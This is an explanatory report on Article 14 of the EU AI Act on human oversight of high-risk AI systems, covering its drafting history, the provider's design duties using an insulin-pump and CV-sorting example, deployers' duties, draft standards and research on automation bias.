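# Article 14 of the EU AI Act: human oversight of high-risk AI systems

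## What Article 14 says, whom it binds and how it was drafted

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) governs human oversight of the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively for as long as the systems are in use. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but as of December 2026 the duties in Article 14 do not yet apply. The first start on 2 December 2027.

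The AI Act applies to AI the same method the EU uses to regulate machinery, toys and medical devices. Whoever brings a product to market must make it meet a list of requirements and, before selling it, show that it does through a procedure called conformity assessment. This helps explain why Article 14 reads more like a rule about a product than a rule for people at work.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is through Annex I of the Act, which lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third party to assess it. A typical example is an AI safety component in a surgical robot. The second is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as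 hiring, education, credit, policing and border control.

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use. In this example, the provider is the company that develops the software, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. A supermarket chain that uses it to shortlist applicants is the deployer (called the "user" in earlier drafts of the Act). The Act has no single noun for the recruiters whom the chain assigns to oversee the tool, so this report calls them "overseers".

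A deployer can unintentionally become a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that isn't high-risk so that it becomes so. For example, a firm that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants would probably take on the provider's duties, including those under Article 14.

### The five paragraphs

The main requirement, in paragraph 1, is that providers must design and develop high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that natural persons can oversee them effectively during use. "Natural persons" is the legal term for human beings, as opposed to companies.

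Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when a system is used as the provider intends and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may well result from ordinary human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A recruiter who lets the CV tool reject people automatically, though the instructions describe it as an aid to shortlisting, is probably misusing it in this way. The paragraph adds that oversight matters particularly where risks persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, record-keeping and accuracy. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, conclude that a provider must meet all the requirements and cannot trade one for another. They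 think it unclear whether a provider who does more than the minimum elsewhere may do less on oversight, and they expect any such margin to be small because every system concerned is already high-risk.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider may build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures beforehand for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For a hiring tool that ranks candidates, the first type could include a screen that hides the ranking until the recruiter has read the CV, and the second could include an instruction that a second recruiter re-read a sample of rejections.

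The Act has no scale for "level of autonomy". Griesel and Matschak point to one in a draft of ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology. It ranges from systems with no automation, through a middle level at which an outside agent is ready to take over, to systems that can change their own goals or field of use without outside control. Griesel and Matschak expect providers and deployers to use this scale in practice, though Article 14 does not require them to.

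Paragraph 4 is the longest and the one that designers will work from. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are enabled, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) Understand properly the relevant capacities and limitations of the system and monitor its operation, with an eye to anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. The text singles out systems that supply recommendations for human decisions, which is exactly what a CV-sorter does.
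- (c) Interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools and methods are available. A recruiter who sees a score of 71 has to be able to find out what it is a score of.
- (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. To override is to replace the system's output with one's own decision.
- (e) Intervene in the operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or something similar, so that the system halts in a safe state, meaning a condition in which the halted system causes no unacceptable harm.

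Paragraph 5 adds that the deployer of a remote biometric identification system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

### Whose duty it is

Paragraph 1 sets requirements for how the system is designed and developed, and paragraph 4 for the state in which it reaches the deployer. None of the first four paragraphs orders anyone to oversee the system. An overseer who approves every output without looking therefore does not breach Article 14, though a provider who supplies a system with no workable way to reverse an output very likely does.

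Other articles specify who is responsible for human oversight. Article 16 obliges providers to ensure that their high-risk systems comply with the full set of requirements that includes Article 14. Article 26 obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Anyone assessing oversight therefore has to examine evidence about both the product and the organisation using it.

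Griesel and Matschak note that a provider who selects the wrong measures, or builds them badly, directly limits what the deployer can oversee, however good the deployer's staff are. They also list questions the Act leaves open for deployers, such as how many qualified people a deployer needs and whether it may hand the oversight to an outside firm. They doubt that such a flexible rule suits high-risk systems.

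Parliament wanted to split the duties between providers and deployers differently. Its June 2023 amendments would have required deployers who exercise control over a system to implement human oversight in accordance with Article 14, using people who were competent, properly qualified and trained, and had the necessary resources. Another amendment would have obliged providers to make overseers specifically aware of automation bias. Neither survived in that form. Negotiators replaced the second with a general duty of AI literacy, which covered a company's own staff and others who operate AI systems on its behalf.

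### How the wording changed

Before the Act, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, set up by the Commission, distinguished three forms of human oversight in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Human-in-the-loop meant that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group thought neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Human-on-the-loop meant that people can intervene while designing the system and can monitor it in operation. Human-in-command meant that people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it. The group also treated oversight as one safeguard among several, so thorough testing could make up for less supervision. Current usage is a little narrower. "In the loop" now generally means that a person must approve each output before it takes effect, and "on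 the loop" means that the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene.

The Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* of February 2020 made these ideas more concrete. A person might have to validate each output before it took effect, or might review it afterwards. A person might also monitor the system live and be able to switch it off, or designers might build in limits at which the system hands the decision over to a human.

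Article 14 includes much of this. Point (d) now covers the power to decide when to use a system, and point (e) covers live intervention. But the strictest option in the White Paper, validation before an output takes effect, did not become a general rule. Griesel and Matschak consider that a missed chance, as they do the lack of rules on how often and how closely humans must be involved in particular sectors. Article 14 therefore requires a human in the loop only in the biometric cases in paragraph 5. In other cases, a provider may choose an on-the-loop design if it is commensurate with the risk.

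The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, agreed its position on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023. The three institutions then settled the text in closed negotiations known as the trilogue. The main changes to paragraphs 1 to 4 were these:

| Passage | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Act as published, July 2024 |
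|---|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Effective oversight, with no mention of proportion | Oversight "as proportionate to the risks associated with those systems" | Close to the Commission's wording |
| 14(2) | Health, safety, fundamental rights | Adds the environment | No environment |
| 14(3), opening | No criterion | Level of automation and context count | "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" |
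| 14(4), opening | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | Appropriate and proportionate | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| 14(4)(a) | "fully understand the capacities and limitations" | A sufficient understanding of the relevant ones | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" |
| 14(4)(e) | A "stop" button or similar procedure | Halt in a safe state, with an exception | "come to a halt in a safe state", with no exception |

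The Commission's "fully understand" became "properly understand the relevant" in the Act. Parliament weakened the requirement, and the trilogue text follows Parliament's version more than the Commission's. Griesel and Matschak explain the change by feasibility, since nobody can completely understand a partly autonomous system and no provider could have met a legal duty to do so. That is their interpretation of the motive, though it is hard to think of a better one. Under the new wording, the dispute is over what counts as "relevant". A provider no longer has to make everything about the system intelligible, but it does have to work out which limitations matter to the person overseeing the system, and it may have to defend that selection later. The Commission's version of the same point also had overseers detecting and addressing anomalies "as soon as possible", a phrase that does not appear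 in the Act.

It is harder to tell whether Parliament or the Council should be credited with proportionality. Griesel and Matschak call it the core element of Parliament's proposal, and Parliament tried to write it into paragraph 1 before negotiators moved it to paragraph 3 in the trilogue. But the proportionality wording at the start of paragraph 4 was also in the Council's text, which is six months older. The Council's French and Czech presidencies had proposed four redrafts affecting Article 14 between January and September 2022, and according to Griesel and Matschak, Parliament adopted most of those changes.

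The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the note that put the compromise before ministers, records the governments' reasons. It says that many of the requirements for high-risk systems were adjusted to be "more technically feasible and less burdensome for stakeholders", and that additions to Articles 13 and 14 allow "more effective cooperation between providers and users". The first reason is consistent with this one phrase, but is only indirect evidence about it because it covers the whole set of requirements.

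Parliament's version already included the term "safe state" before the trilogue. Critics of the Commission's draft had objected that a stop button alone can do harm. Griesel and Matschak give the example of a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation, where switching it off could kill the patient. Parliament also wanted an exception for cases in which human interference would increase the risks or impair the system's performance, judged by the state of the art. The negotiators kept the safe state and dropped the exception, a choice that Griesel and Matschak find hard to understand.

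The omission of the exception is perhaps less puzzling than they suggest. The safe-state requirement already covers surgery, because a halt that endangers the patient is not a halt in a safe state, and the provider has to design a better one, such as a handover to a conventional monitor. The exception would have gone further by letting a provider argue that its system outperforms people and so needs no stop function at all, which is the claim that oversight exists to check. However, the Act has no answer for tasks so fast or so precise that any intervention makes things worse. Providers of such systems can rely only on the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate".

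The final text also corrected two smaller problems. The Commission had written "individuals", and the German version had "Personen", which left some doubt about whether a company could count as the overseer. The final text removed that doubt by using "natural persons". Parliament had also changed "user" to "deployer" throughout the definitions but left "user" in paragraph 3. Griesel and Matschak, who worked from the provisional agreement of early 2024, asked for a correction, and the published Act uses "deployer" in that paragraph.

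### Human review and the high-risk class

Under the Commission's draft classification guidelines, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by putting a person between the system and the decision. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises the passage, human involvement cannot change the purpose or the area for which a provider intends a system, so it has no effect on classification. The Act requires human oversight of a system once it is high-risk.

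Having a human reviewer does not in itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The Council's 2022 text came closer to allowing this, since it would have exempted systems whose output is "purely accessory" to the decision. Under the Act as adopted, a provider who wants to stay out of the class has to fit one of the exceptions in Article 6(3), for instance the one for a system that performs only a narrow procedural task.

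Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider markets it for broad use and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough where the sales material promotes such uses. Arthur Cox adds that the Commission would assess several systems acting together, including AI agents that coordinate linked actions, as a single system where their combined purpose is high-risk. A provider therefore could not avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a hiring tool into parts that look harmless separately.

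The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. They are also still a draft, which the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. According to the compliance-software company Secure Privacy, the consultation was extended to 23 July, and a final version is due by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) does not list adoption among the developments of the fortnight to 24 November.

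### Dates, enforcement and fines

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, such as the CV-sorter, and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems, such as the surgical robot. (Arthur Cox's table wrongly gives the 2026 date for both.) In 2026 the EU postponed both dates through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline updated 21 October 2026).

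The Omnibus changed when Article 14 applies but not its wording. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, marks all of the Omnibus's additions and amendments, and there are none in this article. Design work that a provider began under the 2024 text therefore remains valid.

According to the draft guidelines, Article 111(2) applies the Act to a high-risk system that was on the market before 2 August 2026 only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The August 2026 cut-off comes from the original Act, and the draft guidelines date from May, so anyone relying on that date should check the amended article first.

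Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that also police product safety, are the main enforcers. Providers decide whether their own systems are high-risk, and these authorities supervise that decision. The Act's chapter on penalties has applied since 2 August 2025, but the human oversight duties for Annex III systems do not start until December 2027, so no company can be fined for breaching them before then.

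Article 99, which sets the maximum fines, does not list Article 14 among the provisions whose breach can be fined. It covers providers through Article 16 and deployers through Article 26. As enacted in 2024, the maximum fine for either is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies.

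## Designing oversight into the system: the provider's task

Article 14 sets out what overseers must be able to do and leaves the design to the provider. Together with Articles 9, 11 and 13, it suggests an order for the work. The provider lists the risks that remain after other safeguards, works out how long a person has to react, chooses the measures, builds the interface and controls, and then writes the instructions and the technical documentation.

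A non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), describes a smart insulin pump, a fictional teaching example that suits every step. The system reads a patient's blood values and proposes the next dose. A doctor must approve or adjust the proposal before the patient loads the pump and takes the insulin. Many pumps on the market are a useful comparison because they adjust the insulin themselves every few minutes.

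### Remaining risks and reaction time

Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, remove or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and control those that remain. Human oversight is mainly a way to control these remaining risks.

In AESIA's example of a failure, a physical fault in the device produces a wrong blood reading, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, no doctor checks it and the patient injects it. The provider should start with a better sensor and a self-test. The remaining risks might include a sensor that drifts while giving plausible numbers, a doctor who approves doses out of habit, and a patient who injects before approval.

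The drifting sensor exposes a weakness in AESIA's design. The doctor validates each dose against blood values that the system itself collected. If those values are wrong but plausible, the doctor compares a wrong dose with wrong data and finds they agree. A provider who had written this risk down would probably require an independent reading, such as a finger-prick test, before any unusual dose.

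Article 9 does not list the risks to look for. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, which four raters classified. None of the 18 requirements in Article 9 addressed a risk source specific to AI, compared with 8 of the 12 in Article 14. The paper derives 40 risk sources from the full set, including automation bias, unsuitable interfaces, overseers who do not understand the system, and missing intervention or stop functions. Providers can use this list as a minimum, but they should also have a lawyer and, for a pump, a clinician review it, because the raters were all AI engineers or researchers at one institution and agreed least on which requirements concern AI-specific risks.

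For each risk, the provider then needs to know how long a wrong output takes to cause harm and how long a person needs to notice, understand and act. Live oversight works only if the person can act before the harm occurs. The Act does not spell out this comparison, but oversight that always comes too late is hardly "effective". *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists a clause headed "Reaction timeframe" in the contents of prEN 18229-3, the draft European standard on human oversight.

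In AESIA's design, a wrong insulin dose does no harm while it waits for a doctor's approval, but delaying a dose the patient needs can. If the only doctor is off duty at night, the patient goes without insulin, so the provider has to set a maximum waiting time and specify what happens when it runs out. No doctor could approve every adjustment an automatic pump makes. A person can only respond to an alarm, and that person may be the patient, who may be asleep when it sounds.

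### Which measures, and who carries them out

The pump needs both types of measure that paragraph 3 allows. The provider could build in a lock on unapproved doses, a maximum dose and an alarm for implausible readings. The hospital would have to supply the rota of doctors, the training and a plan for working without the system. AESIA puts much of this into a "governance model", which the provider drafts and the deployer adapts. It includes medical, technical and risk staff and procedures for handling alerts.

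Leaving too much to the deployer is risky. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that deployers do not have to implement the measures that providers specify, because the duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight arrangements. This may understate Article 26, which leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for implementing those measures and so seems to assume that they will. But because the legal force of these measures is in dispute, a provider should not rely on them for a patient's safety when it can build a safeguard, such as a lock, into the system.

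### In the loop or on the loop

The biggest design choice is whether a person must review an output before it takes effect. AESIA usually recommends human-in-the-loop for high-risk uses, even at high volume, and insists on it for the pump. It advises against human-on-the-loop because harm to fundamental rights is hard to undo.

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that Article 14 requires on-the-loop oversight. They distinguish being on the loop from being in the loop by the person's causal role in the process. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without them, and on the loop if the system runs by default and they can prevent or change what it does. Someone whose approval is required is therefore in the loop, while someone who has ten minutes to veto an output is on the loop, even if their screens look almost the same. On this account,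 a doctor who clicks "approve" on every dose without thinking is part of the process but is not overseeing it.

Much of the text supports them. Points (d) and (e) of paragraph 4 refer to reversing an output and interrupting a system, which makes most sense when the process runs without the overseer.

Two passages fit Baum and Laux's account less well. Point (b) particularly concerns systems that make recommendations for human decisions, where the overseer is often the person who decides. Baum and Laux reply that one person can hold both roles, and that designers should treat the combination as a problem to manage. Paragraph 5 is harder for them to explain because its two-person check on biometric matches is a gate by their own definition, yet it appears in an article entitled "Human oversight". The best answer is probably that paragraph 5 adds a gate to ordinary oversight, and its words "in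 addition" give that reading some support.

AESIA's recommendation is better as engineering advice than as a reading of the law, because the Act has no general preference for human-in-the-loop oversight. AESIA also describes on-the-loop oversight as happening afterwards, which leaves out the person who watches live and can stop an output before it takes effect. But paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risk, and injected insulin cannot be removed, so an approval step is easy to justify for this pump.

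The approval step does not by itself satisfy Article 14, because the doctor also needs the time, the authority and some independent basis for judgement. Where the front-line decision-maker is also the overseer, Baum and Laux suggest adding someone outside the routine who reviews patterns across many decisions. At a hospital, that reviewer might notice that one batch of sensors leads to unusually high doses, which a doctor looking at one patient would miss.

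### The interface and the controls

AESIA wants the interface to suit each group that uses it. Doctors should see, in medical language, whether the doses are having the intended effect. Technicians need the same information in technical terms, and patients need an explanation like the one their doctor would give at a check-up. AESIA also recommends counterfactual explanations, which could show the doctor how the pump's proposed dose would change if the last reading were lower.

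The Act lists disregarding, overriding and reversing an output separately but defines none of them. In their ordinary meanings they call for different functions:

| Control | What the overseer does | On the pump | What the provider builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Decides without using the output | The doctor ignores a proposed 8 units and works out the dose in the usual way | A way to prescribe that does not start from the proposal |
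| Override | Replaces the output with their own decision | The doctor changes 8 units to 5 | An editable dose and a log of both figures |
| Reverse | Undoes an output after accepting it or after it takes effect | The doctor withdraws an approved dose before the patient injects | A recall function with a clear cut-off |
| Stop | Halts the system in a safe state | The doctor or patient switches off the AI's dosing | A fallback that keeps the patient safe |

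Software cannot undo the injection, and afterward a doctor can only treat its effects, for instance with sugar. The provider should state the point after which an action cannot be reversed and put stronger controls before it. AESIA asks for a record of both the action the system proposed and the one the person took, which also lets a reviewer see how often doctors disagree with the system.

Stopping is the hardest of the four to define. AESIA calls for a mechanism that deactivates the system immediately and a continuity plan to restore the service. The Act also requires the system to halt in a safe state, which for an insulin pump depends on the patient. Cutting off insulin is the safe choice when blood sugar is falling but can be dangerous when it is high, and a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without any insulin.

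The provider therefore has to ensure that stopping the AI does not automatically stop the insulin. In AESIA's version this is fairly simple, because the system stops making proposals and the doctor prescribes by hand, provided that a doctor is available. An automatic pump could return to a fixed rate set earlier by the doctor, suspend delivery if blood sugar is low, and sound an alarm. A button that only cut the power would not satisfy point (e), even though it would stop the system in the everyday sense.

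### Instructions and technical documentation

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, including the technical means of interpreting outputs. In the pump's instructions, the provider should tell the hospital who may approve a dose, how long a proposal may wait, which readings to distrust, when a recall stops working, and what the pump does after a stop.

The technical documentation under Article 11 and Annex IV is for authorities and outside assessors, and includes an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. The provider can use it to record why it chose an approval step, how it calculated the reaction time and what its tests found. AESIA's guide lists 32 items of documentation for providers and deployers together, including manuals for the interface, the stop mechanism and a mode that produces deliberate errors to test overseers. Many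 entries repeat the same request for a different article of the Act, so a provider could sensibly merge them. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

AESIA leaves the level of autonomy to the deployer and has the provider supply the mechanisms for each level. That choice is limited, because under paragraph 3 the provider identifies the oversight measures before sale. If the provider's risk assessment depends on a doctor approving every dose, the provider cannot also offer the hospital a setting that turns approval off.

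### AI agents and the limits of live control

Gardhouse and colleagues think that paragraph 4 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals through long sequences of actions with little supervision. Agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for a person to follow, especially when several interact. An automatic kill switch needs triggers specified in advance, which is difficult for an agent in unfamiliar situations. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which may no longer exist after an agent has sent a payment or deleted a file.

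Meeting Article 14 is a condition of selling a high-risk AI system. If nobody can follow or halt an agent that screens job applicants, the provider may not sell it for that use. The agent's failure to meet the rule does not show that the rule is unworkable.

Baum and Laux describe "anticipatory" oversight, in which a person sets limits on what a system may do, inspects how it behaves and revises the limits. The pump's maximum dose is a simple example of such a limit. They think this approach may still work where agents are too fast or opaque for live review. Limits alone would probably not satisfy Article 14, because point (e) requires a way to interrupt the running system, and Baum and Laux's own definition of an overseer requires someone in a position to monitor and intervene.

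A stronger design combines the two. The hiring agent could search, rank and draft freely, while the system holds every rejection in a queue until a recruiter releases it. The queue gives the recruiter time to react, which the agent's speed had removed. It also takes away some of the autonomy that makes agents attractive, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, but the Act deliberately imposes that restriction on high-risk uses. This design does not address their other complaint, that a company building an agent on someone else's general-purpose model may not get enough information about the model to explain its limits to overseers.

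### The draft standard

A harmonised standard is supposed to turn these choices into testable requirements. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are drafting the AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. An entry from Serbia's standards institute, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229* (2025), shows that a single draft, prEN 18229-1, originally covered oversight, logging and transparency. In March 2026 ISS registered a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. By the end of May DIN, Germany's standards institute, listed Part 3 as covering only human oversight.

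Only the scope and contents list of prEN 18229-3 are free to read; the full draft costs at least €105.20. The contents list names three categories of measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. For the pump, these could be a weekly check of past doses, an alarm for a strange reading and a nurse watching a screen. None of the three headings refers to approving each output in advance. This fits Baum and Laux's view better than AESIA's, but headings are weak evidence.

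The list also has separate clauses for disregard, override, reversal and the transition to a safe state. Another clause is headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", the problem that agents and automatic pumps raise. The heading does not show whether the draft restricts such systems or allows them with other safeguards.

CEN and CENELEC missed the 30 April 2025 deadline for the standards, which the Commission had set in its first request in 2023. In October 2025 they decided that drafts could go straight to publication after a positive vote at the enquiry stage, without the usual formal vote on the final text, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This saves time, but national bodies lose their vote on the text as revised after comments.

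A companion draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to enquiry in May 2026. The oversight draft followed on 7 August, and its German public enquiry closed on 7 October, according to DIN. No result appears to be public as of early December. Gardhouse and colleagues expected the high-risk standards in the last quarter of 2026, which now looks optimistic for the oversight standard.

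According to ETUC, the Commission proposed in 2025 that the high-risk rules should apply only once standards and other support were available. The Omnibus set fixed dates instead, so a provider should plan to comply whether or not a standard is finished.

Critics also object to how the standards are developed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public cannot see whom the experts work for. When the group asked for the experts' affiliations, the European Commission replied that the responsible department held no documents showing them. The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, but suggested ways to make the process more open (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026)). Two days later she publicised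 her call for the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

Commission guidelines could fill some of the gap, but the draft classification guidelines offer little help with meeting Article 14. In May 2026, Schnitzer and colleagues still expected further guidance from the Commission's AI Office, so providers should check whether it has appeared before they settle a design.

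### Self-assessment or an outside assessor

Once CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must initially assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Following a draft does not create this presumption. Standards are voluntary, so a provider may comply in another way, but it must then demonstrate without the presumption that the system meets the requirements.

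Article 43, as enacted in 2024, determines who checks that case before sale:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring or credit | The provider itself, with or without a harmonised standard |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider itself or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
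| Annex I products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, normally a notified body |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Common specifications are rules the Commission can adopt if the standards process fails. As of December 2026 the oversight standard is unfinished, so unless it or common specifications are ready in time, providers of biometric systems will not be able to assess their own systems.

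Under the EU's medical device rules, a notified body would examine the insulin pump's oversight design along with the rest of the product. The provider of a CV-sorter checks its own quality management and technical documentation and signs a declaration of conformity. The company that buys the CV-sorter may therefore be the first outsider to find out whether recruiters can catch its mistakes.

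## Assigning overseers and testing whether they catch errors: the deployer's task

From 2 December 2027, Article 26 requires the supermarket chain that buys the CV-sorter to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the provider's instructions, and monitor how the system operates. If the chain has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority and stop using the system.

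### What a recruiter needs

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe a typical screening system. The software extracts facts from each CV and job description, converts them into numbers, scores how well the two match and ranks the applicants. The recruiter gets a shortlist and makes the final decision. For that recruiter, Article 26 comes down to fairly ordinary things:

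| Duty | What it means for the recruiter | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can judge whether an applicant suits the job without seeing the score | The chain gives the task to someone who has never hired for the role |
| Training | Has practised on this system's typical mistakes, such as a qualification it failed to extract | Staff watch a one-hour video about AI in general |
| Authority | Can move an applicant up or down the list | Only a manager can change the ranking |
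| Support | Has enough time per case and can open rejected applications | 400 applications in four hours, or 36 seconds each |
| Following the instructions | Uses the ranking for the jobs and in the way the provider describes | The chain uses a tool built for shop staff to select accountants |
| Monitoring | Someone tracks errors, complaints and selection rates over time | Each recruiter sees only their own cases |

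Deployers can easily forget to give overseers access to rejected applications. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist can spot a weak applicant whom the software ranked too high, but not a qualified electrician whom it ranked 240th after missing their certificate.

Formal authority may not be enough either. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, held interviews and workshops with 13 HR and banking professionals for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The participants saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI system, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

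McClune (2026) argues in an opinion column, *AI's human in the loop means you*, that the systems penalise the person who can override them. A company can do this without meaning to. If the software requires a written reason for departing from the ranking but not for accepting it, and the company counts completed cases per hour, every override takes the recruiter extra time and lowers their figures.

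Recruiters without real power also create a problem under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. *Los seres humanos en la toma de decisiones automatizada* (Levitina, 2024) discusses official guidelines under which human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) draws on the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment about credit scores to argue that a company can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make an automated decision under the GDPR if the score determines the outcome.

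### Awareness of automation bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names any. But Article 14(4)(b) requires only that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of it, not that anyone reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will do no more than they could get away with under this wording, such as putting a warning on the login screen.

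They suggest that the wording may be weak because researchers do not yet know enough about what causes automation bias in high-risk uses or how to correct it. They also see a value judgement in the decision to name only this bias. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. This suggests that legislators worried less about people wrongly rejecting an AI system's recommendation than about people wrongly following it. A provider might then design a system that encourages too many overrides, which would harm the deployer and the people affected.

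Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the duty concerning automation bias doesn't match its causes. Tiredness, workload, training, accountability for results and screen design all affect the bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the employer controls most of the rest, and Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers must address it anyway, because Article 14 should inform what training and support are "necessary". They also think that a provider's measures have to work in practice, since Article 14(1) requires oversight to be effective. Both readings are plausible, but no court has ruled on them because the duties do not yet apply.

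Enforcement would be difficult even if courts agreed. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves bias, because a recruiter may have agreed with a bad ranking for other reasons. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the evidence to come mainly from expert witnesses reviewing working conditions and records. For example, time stamps could show that a recruiter approved rankings faster than anyone could read the CVs.

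### What experiments have found

Several experiments have found that wrong advice makes experts perform worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' from 82.3% to 45.5%.

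Training in AI does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Half could consult unmodified advice from ChatGPT-4o, and half could consult advice with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The group offered unmodified advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the group offered advice with errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

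Those scores average over all six cases, so the loss on the three with wrong advice was probably larger. Every participant had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that the training wasn't enough to prevent the loss, but not how much it helped.

Explanations may not help much either. *From model failure to system harm*, an article on AI safety in healthcare, cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from following the bad advice. A provider who relies on explanations to make overseers effective should therefore test whether they work.

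The Joint Research Centre's experiment is the closest to the recruiter's job, and its results are more complicated. Gaudeul and colleagues first had 528 people add up numbers and play a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models' inputs included gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out. 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany then each chose between two applicants 12 times, either unaided or with a recommendation from one of the models. Their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed.

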